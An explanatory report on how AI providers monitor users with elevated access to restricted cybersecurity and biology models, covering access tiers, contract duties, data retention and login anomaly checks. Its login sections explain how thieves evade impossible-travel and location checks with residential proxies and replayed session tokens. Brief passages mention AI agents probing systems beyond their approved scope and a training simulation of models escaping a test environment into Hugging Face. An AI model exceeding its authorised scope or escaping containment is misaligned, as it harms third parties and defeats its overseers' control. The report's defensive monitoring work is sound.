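# Monitoring users with elevated access to AI models: anomaly signals, and when privacy-preserving controls should replace detailed logging

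## Who gets elevated permissions, and what monitoring can record

Companies that run advanced AI models limit what the public can do with them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models decline many requests for code that breaks into computer systems, and Anthropic's most capable public model also restricts help with much laboratory biology. Some people need this help for legitimate reasons. A security team attacks its own company's network to find weaknesses before criminals do, and a gene-therapy laboratory redesigns viruses to carry treatments into cells.

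Providers, the companies that run the models and grant access to them, have set up trusted access programmes for such people. These programmes vet applicants and give those who pass a model that refuses fewer requests, or a model closed to the public. An approved person or organisation is an elevated-permission user. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, provides for adjusted safeguards in some "dual-use" areas, where the same methods serve both defence and attack.

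A provider approves an applicant based on what they can show when they apply, then uses monitoring to check whether their work matches. Monitoring requires the provider, or a cloud company working with it, to keep the model on its own machines. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that identity checks, logging and the power to revoke access should all grow with a model's capability. They point out that once someone downloads a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, the developer loses those powers over that copy.

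### What an approval changes

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, has two tiers above the standard service, Blue and Red. On the standard service, a system-level safeguard screens security requests and blocks some before the user gets an answer. The model's training also leads it to decline certain requests, even with that screening off. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced the tiers on 10 August. At launch, Blue removed the screening from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model. Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and to do better at tasks such as writing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

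OpenAI measured the difference with an internal test of advanced requests, including chaining exploits, bypassing a login and gaining administrator powers. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, compared with 57.3% for the older GPT-5.5-Cyber. The test measures how often a model complies, not how much harm its answers could do. Monitoring teams still have to account for the gap between Blue users of GPT-5.6 Sol, who were refused nearly every time on these requests, and Red users of GPT-5.6-Cyber, who rarely were.

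Blue was meant for more routine work, such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking that a patch holds. There was demand for it. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been facing high refusal rates from the leading companies' models.

The tiers have since become more complicated because OpenAI has released newer models and treats some of them differently. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed the following arrangement.

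| Model | Standard service | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards in most cases | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
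| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The second row reads "most cases" because Blue users can get fewer refusals on those three models, but only if their organisation also holds Red approval. Monitoring rules must therefore account for the model and the organisation, as well as the user's Blue status, to determine what a given request was allowed to do.

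Approval also has no effect on its own. An administrator has to enable Daybreak for particular users or projects, and those who use it through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, then have to turn on a toggle that is off by default. Software that calls the model through the API specifies the tier in the request. The provider can therefore tell whether the user asked for reduced safeguards on each request. If an approved account doesn't ask for reduced safeguards, it is close to an ordinary account for that request.

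Anthropic uses different model names for different levels of access. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Anthropic introduced the split in June. Fable's safeguards were then largely classifiers, separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and keep the main model from answering, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests instead, and the user was notified. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic released Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies.

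That group is no longer so small. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's list of models that need extra safeguards, still lists Mythos 5.2 as limited to approved partners and Fable 5.2 as generally available. But Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now includes Mythos in all three of its tiers. Defense Access accepts individuals as well as organisations and has no default cap on users. Red Team Access, for teams that mainly carry out authorised attacks, allows up to 75 people, and Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids, allows up to 25. On 30 November, Anthropic also opened Mythos 5.2 to verified public-sector security teams on Amazon's cloud for the US government (*Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities*, 2026).

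The name "Mythos" in a log is therefore not enough to identify which safeguards applied. A lone bug hunter and a team that tests flight systems may both be using it under different safeguards. Approval for cybersecurity also leaves the biology safeguards in place, so a request about pathogens from a penetration tester (someone hired to test a system by attacking it) falls outside the approval.

### Why these users need different monitoring

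When a model refuses a risky request from an ordinary account, the refusal stops the work and also gives the provider a signal to monitor. For example, a provider has reason to review an account that triggers the same refusal forty times in one evening. When an account has elevated permissions, the model answers these requests, so the work goes ahead and the provider has no refusals to count.

The refusals that remain are hard to interpret. Anthropic tells members of its programme to expect some blocks on work their tier permits. *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, OpenAI's guide for administrators, lists several possible causes of unexpected refusals, including outdated credentials, a wrong model setting and a real policy limit. A count of refusals could therefore make a clumsy but honest customer look worse than a careful attacker. A few kinds of request are forbidden at every level. Anthropic's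 list includes extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which flood a system until it fails) and anything with a stated malicious purpose, although competent attackers will not reveal their purpose.

Honest work can also look exactly like an attack. One of the prompts OpenAI published in August asks for a tool that gets around the password prompts on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies. Of the four set-ups the company compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. A penetration tester might need such a tool to show a client what a stolen laptop would expose, and a thief could use the same code. Under OpenAI's policy on cyber abuse, dual-use work becomes abuse when the person has malicious intent, has no authorisation or goes beyond it. Authorisation usually means a contract or a letter from the system's owner, and neither need appear in the conversation with the model, so even a reviewer who reads every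 word may not be able to tell whether the work is abuse.

Biology skills with legitimate uses can also be misused. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on predicting how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The company noted that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Judging requests one at a time can also miss forms of misuse that are detectable only across many requests. Anthropic gives this as the reason it needs to store a window of usage for its most capable models. A question about one company's mail server is unremarkable, and so is a question about a known flaw in that brand of server, or about how to move a large file quietly. If one account sends all three in sequence over two days, the user may be planning to steal the company's data. Cross-request monitoring analyses requests together, over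 time or across accounts, and it matters most where individual requests no longer trigger a refusal.

### What monitoring looks for

An approval can go wrong in five ways. Several of them may produce the same odd activity, but each requires different evidence to confirm it and a different remedy.

The applicant may have lied, for example by registering a plausible security firm and describing defensive work while intending something else. Providers check identity and business records to prevent this. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page gives two related grounds for caution: an organisation might divert the capabilities elsewhere, or someone might compel it to give up its access. If an account has misused the model since its first day, it has no honest history, so comparing its activity with its own past won't reveal the misuse. It is more useful to compare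 that activity with what the applicant declared.

An insider at an honest customer is harder to detect, because the company passed its checks legitimately and the employee logs in from the right office with the right device. Little stands out except the work itself, such as a target the team has no contract to test, or a sudden interest in matters that none of the employee's colleagues are working on. Background checks, which Anthropic expects of organisations in its two higher tiers, lower the odds of insider misuse but cannot catch a person who turns dishonest later.

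Someone who steals an approved user's credential also gains that user's elevated access. The credential may be a password, an open session or an API key, which is the string a program uses to identify itself. Anthropic shortens the time a thief can use a stolen key in its Defense tier by limiting keys to seven days, and it will stop accepting keys there on 15 December 2026. An account's own history is most useful in cases of theft, because the thief and the approved user are unlikely to have the same habits.

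A customer may also resell access or pass it on. OpenAI forbids resale, building Daybreak into products for outsiders, and proxying (relaying other people's requests through an approved account). Anthropic allows some work for clients after a further approval. In what it calls a managed service, the customer's staff operate the model and clients receive only the finished work. When a customer resells or shares access, every login may be genuine, but a team of six does not normally work the hours of sixty people or take on as wide a range of unrelated tasks.

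The last case can arise without a dishonest person. An AI agent is a model that carries out a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or opening network connections, with little supervision between them. An agent asked to test a single server might exceed its task by also probing a neighboring machine because the first had a link to it. Identity checks don't help here, since the right person is logged in and meant no harm. OpenAI lists both misuse and misalignment (a model acting against its users' or makers' intentions) as risks of running models with reduced safeguards. It recommends keeping such agents away from production systems and the open internet, and reviewing certain actions before they take effect.

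### What a provider can record

The records available for this work are of three kinds, and they differ in how much they disclose about misuse and about the customer.

Usage patterns are the least intrusive data to record. They cover how many requests an account makes and how often, which parts of the API it calls, at what hours, and how much computing it uses. An analyst can use them to spot a possible reseller or a runaway agent, but not to tell whether a company is testing its own server or attacking a competitor's. They can also reveal sensitive information about the customer. For example, a security team that suddenly works through the night on a Sunday has probably had a break-in.

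Authentication data consists of login attempts, access key use, and session patterns. It is the best evidence of a stolen credential, and the provider can collect it without seeing anyone's prompts. It is much less useful against an insider or a dishonest applicant, because they log in with their own credentials.

Records of model interactions include prompts, answers, the model's intermediate reasoning and its tool calls. A reviewer can see what someone was trying to do only in these records, so they are the main evidence about an insider, an applicant who lied to get access, or an agent that went beyond its task. They are also the records customers least want to hand over. A penetration tester's prompts may contain a client's name, a diagram of its network and a list of unfixed flaws, which would give anyone who stole the log much of an attack plan. The records can also contain personal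 data and trade secrets, which the customer may be legally required to protect.

The first two kinds are metadata, meaning facts about a request other than its content, such as its time, account, network address, model and size. Content is the text, code, files and images in prompts and answers, and it makes up most of the third kind. The distinction is less clear when software reads the content and stores only a label. OpenAI counts the outputs of its classifiers as metadata "derived from" customer content. A label such as "probable exploit development" reveals far less than the prompt, but much more than a timestamp. A provider that promises to keep only metadata may still keep such labels, so customers may want to ask.

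### Detailed logging and zero data retention

Detailed logging means storing content for a set period in a form that the provider's staff can read under some conditions. OpenAI's API default is typical. OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs for all use of the API's features. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where that is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

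Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider does not keep content after processing a request, apart from stated exceptions. OpenAI customers need approval to use it. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an uploaded image, OpenAI retains the image for manual review even under ZDR. Some API features also store what OpenAI calls application state, which is data a feature needs in order to work, such as a saved conversation. Features that OpenAI lists as ineligible for ZDR may still store this data after a customer turns ZDR on. An auditor should therefore ask about both the abuse log and any other stored data.

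Monitoring can continue under ZDR. The exclusion in OpenAI's terms covers customer content but not facts such as the account and the time of a request. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention by default for its most capable models but allows some customers a temporary ZDR arrangement. Its real-time classifiers and enforcement still apply to those customers' traffic. However, the provider can no longer review the text of past requests. If an alert on Thursday raises doubts about a request from Monday, the reviewer may know only who sent it, when and to which model.

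Elevated permissions and data retention are set separately. OpenAI warns administrators that turning on Daybreak does not turn on zero data retention (ZDR), and that they should confirm which terms cover a project before work begins. The two are linked at the highest level of access, GPT-6 Cyber, where API projects with ZDR generally also need Private Safety Processing, OpenAI's automated monitoring that alerts staff without showing them the content. Anthropic's counterpart, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets customers store the monitored records in their own cloud accounts.

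### The order of the work

Monitoring begins with defining approved use, including which people may use which models and systems, and for what kind of task. Without that definition, the provider has no baseline, the record of normal or approved activity to compare new activity against, and cannot tell whether a strange request falls outside approved use. With a baseline, the provider can watch for anomaly signals, which are measurable departures from it. Most of these signals will have innocent causes, so someone has to weigh them, individually and together, before deciding on a response, such as asking the customer a question or ending its access.

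The remaining decision is what the provider may store. It depends on which signals the other steps need and how much confidentiality the customer can give up to supply them. Although this decision logically comes last, the provider has to make it before the first request arrives, because no one can later review data that wasn't stored.

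## Turning an approval into rules that can be checked

A customer's application for access supplies most of the baseline before the account sends its first request. It should establish who may use the model, from which project and network, for what work, on whose systems, and until when. Software can check every request against some of these details. Checking others, such as whether a system's owner agreed to a test, requires documents and people outside the provider's records.

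### What applicants have to state

Companies applying for Daybreak may have to describe their security work and name the OpenAI account they expect to use. They also go through a "know your business" check with Persona, an identity-verification firm, before OpenAI decides whether they are eligible. OpenAI's current application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, requires applicants to be willing to answer further questions after access begins. In 2025, Google DeepMind similarly proposed that users state their use case and pass identity checks.

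The provider learns from an identity check whom to hold responsible. It can also compare later activity with a use-case statement, but only if the statement is specific enough for that activity to contradict it. Almost any request fits "defensive security research", whereas "Four people will test our mobile app's login servers until March" gives the provider a number of users, a target and an end date to check.

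OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits each customer to the activities described in its approved application, such as vaccine development or genomics. A laboratory approved for diagnostics that begins redesigning viruses is outside its approved use, even if the new work is legitimate.

The cybersecurity terms define approved use more broadly, as legitimate, defensive and authorised security work. If a bank applied to review code and later began attacking its own servers, that work might still fit the definition, but the bank would have to tell OpenAI if its application was no longer accurate. The monitoring team therefore needs the applicant's answers as well as the contract.

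### The conditions on a Daybreak account

According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a Blue approval applies only to the authorised person or service, the account and project, the model, and the product through which they use it. A request that differs in any of these falls outside the approval, even if it comes from the approved company.

Daybreak stays off until an administrator enables it, which is done separately for the API and for ChatGPT and Codex. For the API, an owner of the customer's API organisation (its account for software access) enables Daybreak for a named project. Project owners cannot do this, and the default project is never eligible. For ChatGPT and Codex, the owner of the company's workspace enables it for chosen roles. Turning Daybreak off for an API project does not remove workspace users' access, so an administrator removing a team has to check both settings.

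Roles can also overlap. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, a guide to its restricted biology models, warns that one role can grant a permission that another has switched off. The approved group's membership list may therefore omit people who have access, so an auditor should check what each person can use.

Controls for individual projects are fairly new. In June 2026, OpenAI still told customers to reserve a whole organisation or workspace for internal security work. A company can now run a public product and an internal Daybreak project in the same API organisation. This is more convenient, but a monitor can no longer distinguish the two by the organisation's ID alone.

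Daybreak is for internal use, which OpenAI defines as "your own authorized team's work". This rules out resale, proxying and selling security services to others. OpenAI directs companies with external uses to a separate partner programme. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. Monitors need to check internal use and permission separately, because a consultancy with a signed letter from its client has permission to test but may still break the internal-use rule by selling a security service.

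New customers also run a test to confirm that their access works. OpenAI suggests asking for a working exploit for a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, to be used only on the customer's own machine. An account's first request may therefore look alarming when it is only this test. A monitoring team can record the test as expected during set-up, as long as this exception doesn't cover later exploit requests.

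### Duties on credentials, reporting and audit

Companies also accept an access addendum, which forms part of their contract. Its terms appear in English in OpenAI's *Solicită acces la Trusted Access for Cyber*, a Romanian version of the application form. The addendum treats the organisation's ID, its API keys and the IDs of specific users as approved credentials. The customer may give access only to its own personnel with a valid need, may not share the credentials with third parties, and is responsible for everything anyone does with them. The customer needs OpenAI's written consent to sell or share the model's capabilities.

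To enforce this, someone has to compare the approved credentials with a current staff list, which only the customer has. If a tester leaves on Friday and her key still works on Monday, OpenAI may see nothing unusual.

Under the cybersecurity terms, a customer must notify OpenAI immediately if it knows of, or reasonably suspects, unauthorised use, including an employee using the model for an unapproved purpose. The biology terms give customers 24 hours. That fixed deadline is easier to audit, although "immediately" sounds stricter. A laboratory that recorded its suspicion at 9 a.m. on Monday and wrote to OpenAI at noon on Tuesday would be three hours late under the biology terms. Under the cybersecurity terms, the customer and OpenAI could argue about whether the same delay was acceptable.

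The biology terms also cover the customer's own controls against insiders, including channels for reporting misconduct, periodic access reviews, and background checks where appropriate. A named person must oversee access and respond to insider threats. The cybersecurity addendum has no equivalent list, although a dishonest penetration tester is also an insider risk.

The addendum also has no audit clause giving OpenAI a right to inspect the customer's records. The nearest provision lets OpenAI demand more documents or assurances before it allows access to continue. OpenAI can also suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. If someone uses the credentials in breach of the addendum and a third party makes a claim, the customer generally has to cover OpenAI's costs, and the main contract's limits on liability don't apply. Customers therefore have strong reasons to control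 access, but they have to supply most of the evidence that they do. They should keep approval records, staff lists and test authorisations ready in case OpenAI asks for them.

### What GPT-6 Cyber requires

OpenAI released its most capable cybersecurity model on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a model for finding exploitable flaws while staying within the scope researchers set. OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which classifies dangerous capabilities. GPT-5.6 Cyber has the lower rating of "High".

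Besides granting Daybreak Red and the separate approval for this model, OpenAI has to verify the organisation's security set-up before anyone can use it. For API access, the set-up has four parts:

1. The customer enforces single sign-on, which makes staff log in through their employer's identity system, wherever it uses Daybreak Red.
2. An owner of the API organisation enables Red for a non-default project, and the team uses a key from that project.
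3. The customer puts its outbound internet addresses on an allowlist, so that requests from other addresses fail.
4. If the project uses ZDR, the customer sets up Private Safety Processing (PSP).

The last two requirements may have exceptions. OpenAI's onboarding guide lists the allowlist as required "by default", and OpenAI says there that ZDR projects "generally" need PSP. An auditor should ask whether the customer has an exemption and record the reason, because a missing control could be a mistake or an approved exception.

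Single sign-on and the allowlist protect against different kinds of theft. When an employer disables a former employee's account, single sign-on stops that person from logging in. A program using an API key doesn't log in this way, so a copied key could still work. The allowlist blocks a copied key used from another network, but it can't stop someone who has broken into the customer's network and sends requests through an approved address.

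Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported that GPT-6 Cyber checks in with OpenAI more often when someone requests high-risk behaviour. Its training included a simulation of an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. The aim was to make the model better at staying out of systems it has been told not to touch.

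That training is most useful when the user describes the scope honestly. A dishonest user can list another company's server as an approved target. Approval for Daybreak doesn't prevent this, because it controls access to the model, while the customer sets the scope of each test. OpenAI tells developers whose agents can take sensitive actions to check each proposed action against the approved scope before it runs. Their software should refuse unauthorised actions, hold ambiguous ones for a person to review, and stop if the review system fails.

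### How long an approval lasts

The cybersecurity addendum requires customers to report material changes to the answers in their application, rather than setting an expiry date for access. Failing to report a change is a material breach of contract. The requirement works only if someone at the customer remembers what the application contained. A year later, the team may have doubled in size and the person who filled in the form may have left.

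Proposals for differential access, which would give defenders more capable AI than potential attackers, include periodic revalidation. The provider would recheck users at set intervals, even if nobody had reported a change. Revalidation would be most useful for catching changes that don't show up in the traffic, such as a change of ownership or the end of a testing contract.

OpenAI already revokes some individual users' approval when their account security changes. Individuals with Blue access need a physical security key and a stricter login setting called Advanced Account Security. If they turn the setting off or no longer have a qualifying key registered, they can lose their approval and must verify their identity again before OpenAI reconsiders them. These checks show that the account is still secure, but they provide little evidence about whether the person's work has changed.

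A provider may also have to revalidate users because of its own mistake. OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and told those users to reapply. A provider can limit removals to the affected accounts only if it records which check each account passed and when.

### A bank's approval as a set of rules

Suppose Aldermere Bank, a fictional company, has approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. Six of its security staff will test its online-banking system from 1 December 2026 to 26 February 2027, using one API project with ZDR. Another company hosts the payment page and has agreed to testing from 11 to 15 January. The bank sets these dates itself and keeps its own list of target systems, because the addendum specifies neither.

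| Term of the approval | Rule that software can check | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Six named employees may use the model | The user identifier on each request is on the staff list | An identifier is missing or unknown |
| Only the internal testing project has Daybreak | The API key belongs to that project, and Daybreak is off in all others | Someone enables Daybreak in another project |
| Requests come from the bank's two outbound addresses | The source address is on the allowlist | A request comes from elsewhere, or someone edits the allowlist |
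| The team may use only GPT-6 Cyber | The model name matches the approval | A request uses Daybreak Red with another model |
| ZDR requires PSP | Both settings are on | PSP is off while ZDR is on |
| The team tests only listed systems | Each target in an agent's proposed action is on the list for that date | An agent proposes another target, and the software blocks it |
| Access ends on 26 February | The request date is within the approved period | A request arrives after that date |
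| The work is internal, with no resale | No complete check: software can count users and look for unusual volume | Activity exceeds what six people would normally produce |
| The payment company consented to testing | No machine can check this: software can confirm only that a letter is on file and in date | The letter is missing or has expired |
| The bank will use the findings for defence | No machine can check this | None; a manager reviews what the team did with the findings |

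The rules about users, projects, addresses, models and dates can be checked with metadata alone. Checking the rule about target systems requires seeing the agent's proposed actions, which are content. The bank can check that rule in its own software, so it doesn't have to give OpenAI a map of its network.

The user rule can't reliably show who sent a request, because it checks an identifier that the customer supplies. OpenAI lets customers attach a "safety identifier" to each user's requests, which can allow OpenAI to suspend one person instead of the whole organisation. If two testers share an identifier, or the bank's software labels every request with the same name, the requests still pass the rule.

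Suppose an agent testing the login page follows a link to the payment company's server on 14 January. The user, project and address are correct, and the target is on that day's list, so the software allows the action. On 18 January, the software should block the same action because the permission has expired.

If the person who signed the payment company's letter had no authority to do so, even the test on 14 January was unauthorised, and none of the rules would detect this. Before testing begins, a bank employee outside the testing team should find the payment company's contact details independently and confirm the permission with someone authorised to give it.

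## Location and login signals

Passwords and keys can be stolen, so a provider judges whether the person logging in is the approved user by comparing the login with earlier ones and checking where the connection came from, which network carried it and what device made it. A provider can keep these records even for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). However, a thief can fake most of these signals, and ordinary travel or office software can make an approved user's login look suspicious.

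### What a provider can infer from a connection

Every request arrives from an IP address, the number the provider's servers use to send back the answer. Mobile carriers, company gateways and VPNs (services that relay a user's traffic through another network) may put thousands of users behind one address. In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) studied a week of traffic at a company that delivers web content worldwide. Over 40% of the traffic came from under 2% of the active addresses, each shared by a large number of users. Two accounts at the same address may therefore belong to strangers, and a provider that blocks the address may cut off many other users.

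Commercial databases match IP addresses to places. *Lost in the Prefix* (Nabi, Bliton et al., 2026) compared four of them with about 37,000 observations from known locations. Depending on the database, the median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks. Fewer than 1% of the locations were in the wrong country, so a provider can usually trust the country, but not the city when someone connects over a mobile network. The researchers excluded addresses that looked like VPNs or shared gateways. For those, even a perfect database gives the location of the gateway, which may be on a different continent from the user.

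A provider can also look up who owns the network. If someone who always logs in from home broadband in Leeds appears on a rented server in a data centre, the provider has reason to look closer. It has much less reason if the user is a company's software calling the API, because companies often run software in data centres. Network registration is weaker evidence of location, since some owners use addresses outside the region where they registered them. *WHEREIS* (2026) found that three location databases recognised between 7% and 92% of such address blocks, depending on the database and the registry.

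Browsers and apps disclose their version, operating system and settings, which a provider can combine into a device fingerprint. A new laptop changes the fingerprint, and a browser extension can too. Elastic's rule for detecting stolen logins, *Okta AiTM Session Cookie Replay*, lists browser extensions as a cause of false alarms. A matching fingerprint is weak evidence that the account's owner is logging in, because thieves use special browsers that imitate other people's devices.

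The session is usually more informative than the login location. After a login, the server gives the browser a session token, a string that saves the user from entering a password again. People change networks during a session whenever they leave the office Wi-Fi, but they rarely move a token from a Mac to a Windows computer. If one token appears on both, someone has probably copied it.

All these facts can be compared with an account's login history. Microsoft, for instance, compares each sign-in with the account's past ones to find unfamiliar properties. This works poorly for a new account. Some checks also finish after the sign-in. Microsoft detects anonymous addresses in real time but calculates impossible travel later, when a thief may already have used the model.

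### Five checks on a login

The simplest check is the allowlist that GPT-6 Cyber requires by default, which needs no location database or login history. A refused request may come from someone using a copied key, or from a customer that changed its internet provider and forgot to update the list.

A login from a new country is weaker evidence. Location databases are accurate enough for the provider to compare the country with those in the account's history. Business trips and VPNs will trigger false alarms, and the check will miss a thief in the customer's own country.

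The provider can also compare the address with lists of known VPNs, proxies (machines that relay other people's traffic) and hosting companies. This flags thieves who use cheap, well-known services, but also people who use a VPN for privacy and penetration testers who use one for work. Hsu and colleagues found that 14% of the traffic from heavily shared addresses came from cloud providers, mostly through proxy services, so plenty of ordinary browsing comes through such services.

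The use of one API key in two places should be interpreted differently for people and for software. A program may run on twenty servers in three countries and use the same key on all of them. The provider can't tell a thief's computer from another of the customer's servers unless the customer has declared where the program runs. Customers can make this check much more useful by giving each program its own key. Aldermere Bank, which sends its requests from two addresses, would then have a clear reason to act if its key appeared at a third.

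The last check, impossible travel, asks whether a person could have got from one login to the next in the time between them.

### The impossible-travel calculation

The calculation uses the distance between the two locations and the time between the two logins:

speed = distance / time

If an account logs in from London and then from Singapore two hours later, a single user would have had to travel about 10,850 km at roughly 5,400 km/h. An airliner flies at about 900 km/h and would need twelve hours. The provider has to convert both login times to the same time zone before calculating the speed. In winter, 9 a.m. in London and 7 p.m. in Singapore are two hours apart, but a program that compares the local times will count ten.

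Location errors hardly matter over this distance. If both locations were wrong by 200 km in the most misleading direction, the speed would still be 10,450 / 2 = 5,225 km/h. Errors matter much more over short distances. If an engineer logs in at her desk and then on her phone ten minutes later, and the database places the phone 200 km away, her apparent speed is 1,200 km/h even though she hasn't moved. A provider should therefore ignore distances that location error could explain. A cut-off of 200 km is too low for phones, because about half of their location errors are larger.

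Even a correct speed calculation can flag innocent activity. One of Aldermere's testers might log in from home in London at 9 a.m., then connect at 11 a.m. to a company VPN that sends her traffic out through Singapore. Or an AI agent she started from London might call the model under her account at 11 a.m. from a cloud company's data centre in Singapore. In both cases, her apparent speed is 5,400 km/h.

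The customer can prevent many of these alerts by declaring its VPN addresses and the regions where its agents run. It can also give each agent its own credential, so that the provider doesn't mistake the agent's activity for an employee's travel. These exceptions should cover only the declared addresses, because a provider that ignored all traffic from Singapore, for example, would also miss someone using a stolen credential there.

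A thief can also avoid the alert by waiting. If someone in Singapore logs in 13 hours after the London login, the apparent speed is about 835 km/h, which is plausible for an airliner.

### Why residential proxies weaken location evidence

A residential proxy sends a customer's traffic out through a device in somebody's home. In most commercial services, according to *Static Attribution of Android Residential Proxy Malware Using Graph Kernels* (2026), the traffic first passes through the proxy company's network. The AI provider sees only the household's IP address, which belongs to an ordinary broadband company. If an account thief uses a proxy device in the approved user's city, the login shows the expected country, an unremarkable network and no apparent travel.

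NetNut, one of these residential proxy networks, had at least 2 million devices, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google’s Continued Disruption of Malicious Residential Proxy Networks* (July 2026). In one week in June, Google saw 316 clusters of hostile activity using suspected NetNut addresses. Google had already disrupted another network, Ipidea, in January. It had seen more than 550 threat groups use Ipidea in a week, according to Help Net Security's *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*. Google expects its disruption of NetNut to have removed millions of devices from the network, but it has also seen proxy companies replace lost devices by buying capacity from competitors.

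Households often don't know their connection is being used as a proxy. Some bought a television box with the proxy software already installed, and others downloaded an app that hid it. Google warns that their legitimate traffic can then look suspicious. An approved user with such a box at home could share an IP address with a criminal, so a provider that bans the address to protect that user may also lock them out.

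Timing can expose some proxies. *Spatial Safeguards*, by GeoComply, which sells location checks, recommends comparing a claimed location with signal travel time. Light takes about 54 milliseconds to travel the 10,850 km from London to Singapore through optical fibre, so a round trip takes at least about 108 milliseconds. With many proxies, the household device acknowledges a connection itself, but replies inside the encrypted session must come from the thief's computer. If the acknowledgements take 10 milliseconds and the encrypted replies take 200, a machine elsewhere is probably involved. A company gateway can produce the same gap, so timing suggests a relay but doesn't show who is using it.

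Location alerts can still catch a careless person using a stolen account, but a location record with no anomalies is poor evidence that the user is the account's owner.

### Evidence on stolen and resold accounts

Criminals steal AI logins in bulk with infostealers, malicious programs that copy passwords, session tokens and keys from infected computers. *Signing in without actually signing in*, by Okta, which sells login software, analysed a collection of stolen data released free on Telegram on 2 August 2026. The data came from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta found 561 session tokens for Anthropic on 404 of the machines, and 164 of the tokens had not expired. It also found 24 working API keys for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter.

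Okta concluded that most of the infected machines held AI-related tokens. That majority depends on counting Google sign-ins, which were on 4,144 machines and also give access to other services such as email. Anthropic's tokens were on about 7% of the machines. Even an unexpired token may not work if the service has cancelled it. The collection is good evidence that AI credentials circulate among criminals, but it doesn't show how many belong to users with elevated permissions.

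Some victims learn from their bill that someone has stolen their AI access. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, described a software architect who received a $25,000 bill and an organisation that lost nearly $1 million before it contained the fraud. But a thief who wants a restricted model for one attack may use it so little that the bill looks normal.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* stated that some attempted misuse of AI models had involved credentials stolen or misappropriated from enterprise customers, and that this was hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Anthropic gave no number of cases, and it was arguing for keeping customers' records at the time. Its reasoning is still sound, because a thief with a valid key can send requests that look ordinary individually.

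Resellers of model access often use accounts that were not stolen. Okta investigated one reseller, Poison Claude, which advertised that it pooled Amazon cloud accounts holding free credits and charged 5–15% of the official price for Anthropic's models. A configuration mistake revealed that it had 881 users. Buyers sent their prompts to Poison Claude, which forwarded them through the pooled accounts. This kind of relay can hide buyers' IP addresses, so the provider may see no suspicious locations. Unusual request volume may be a better signal.

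### What stronger authentication adds

With a hardware security key, a user needs a physical device to log in. The key responds only to the genuine website, so a fake login page can't collect anything reusable. Passkeys work similarly, using a secret that can be stored on a phone, computer or security key. Both make stolen passwords much less useful, but neither stops someone who copies a session token after login. Okta found criminal tools that load stolen session data into a browser and have proxy settings, which also let a thief avoid impossible-travel alerts.

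Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. Under OAuth, a widely used standard for granting access, a program can exchange its ID and a secret for a token that soon expires. A stolen one-hour token works for at most an hour, compared with up to a week for the seven-day keys in Anthropic's Defense tier. A thief who also copies the longer-lived secret can request new tokens, so customers need to keep that secret in protected storage instead of a plain-text settings file, where infostealers look for it.

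Device binding makes a copied token fail on another machine. In one version, Device Bound Session Credentials, the browser must prove it holds a cryptographic key tied to the original device. Chrome 145 for Windows, released in March 2026, can support this, but each website must also add support. An attacker who controls the approved user's computer can still act through it.

When an approved user's session appears in a new country, the user could be travelling or someone could have copied their token. Device binding makes a copied token much less likely, leaving mostly travel, a VPN or a compromised laptop as explanations.

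### The unauthorised use of Mythos

These measures might not have stopped the best-known case of unauthorised access to a restricted model. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few members of a private online forum were using Mythos Preview, an early version that Anthropic had offered to selected companies. They had gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model.

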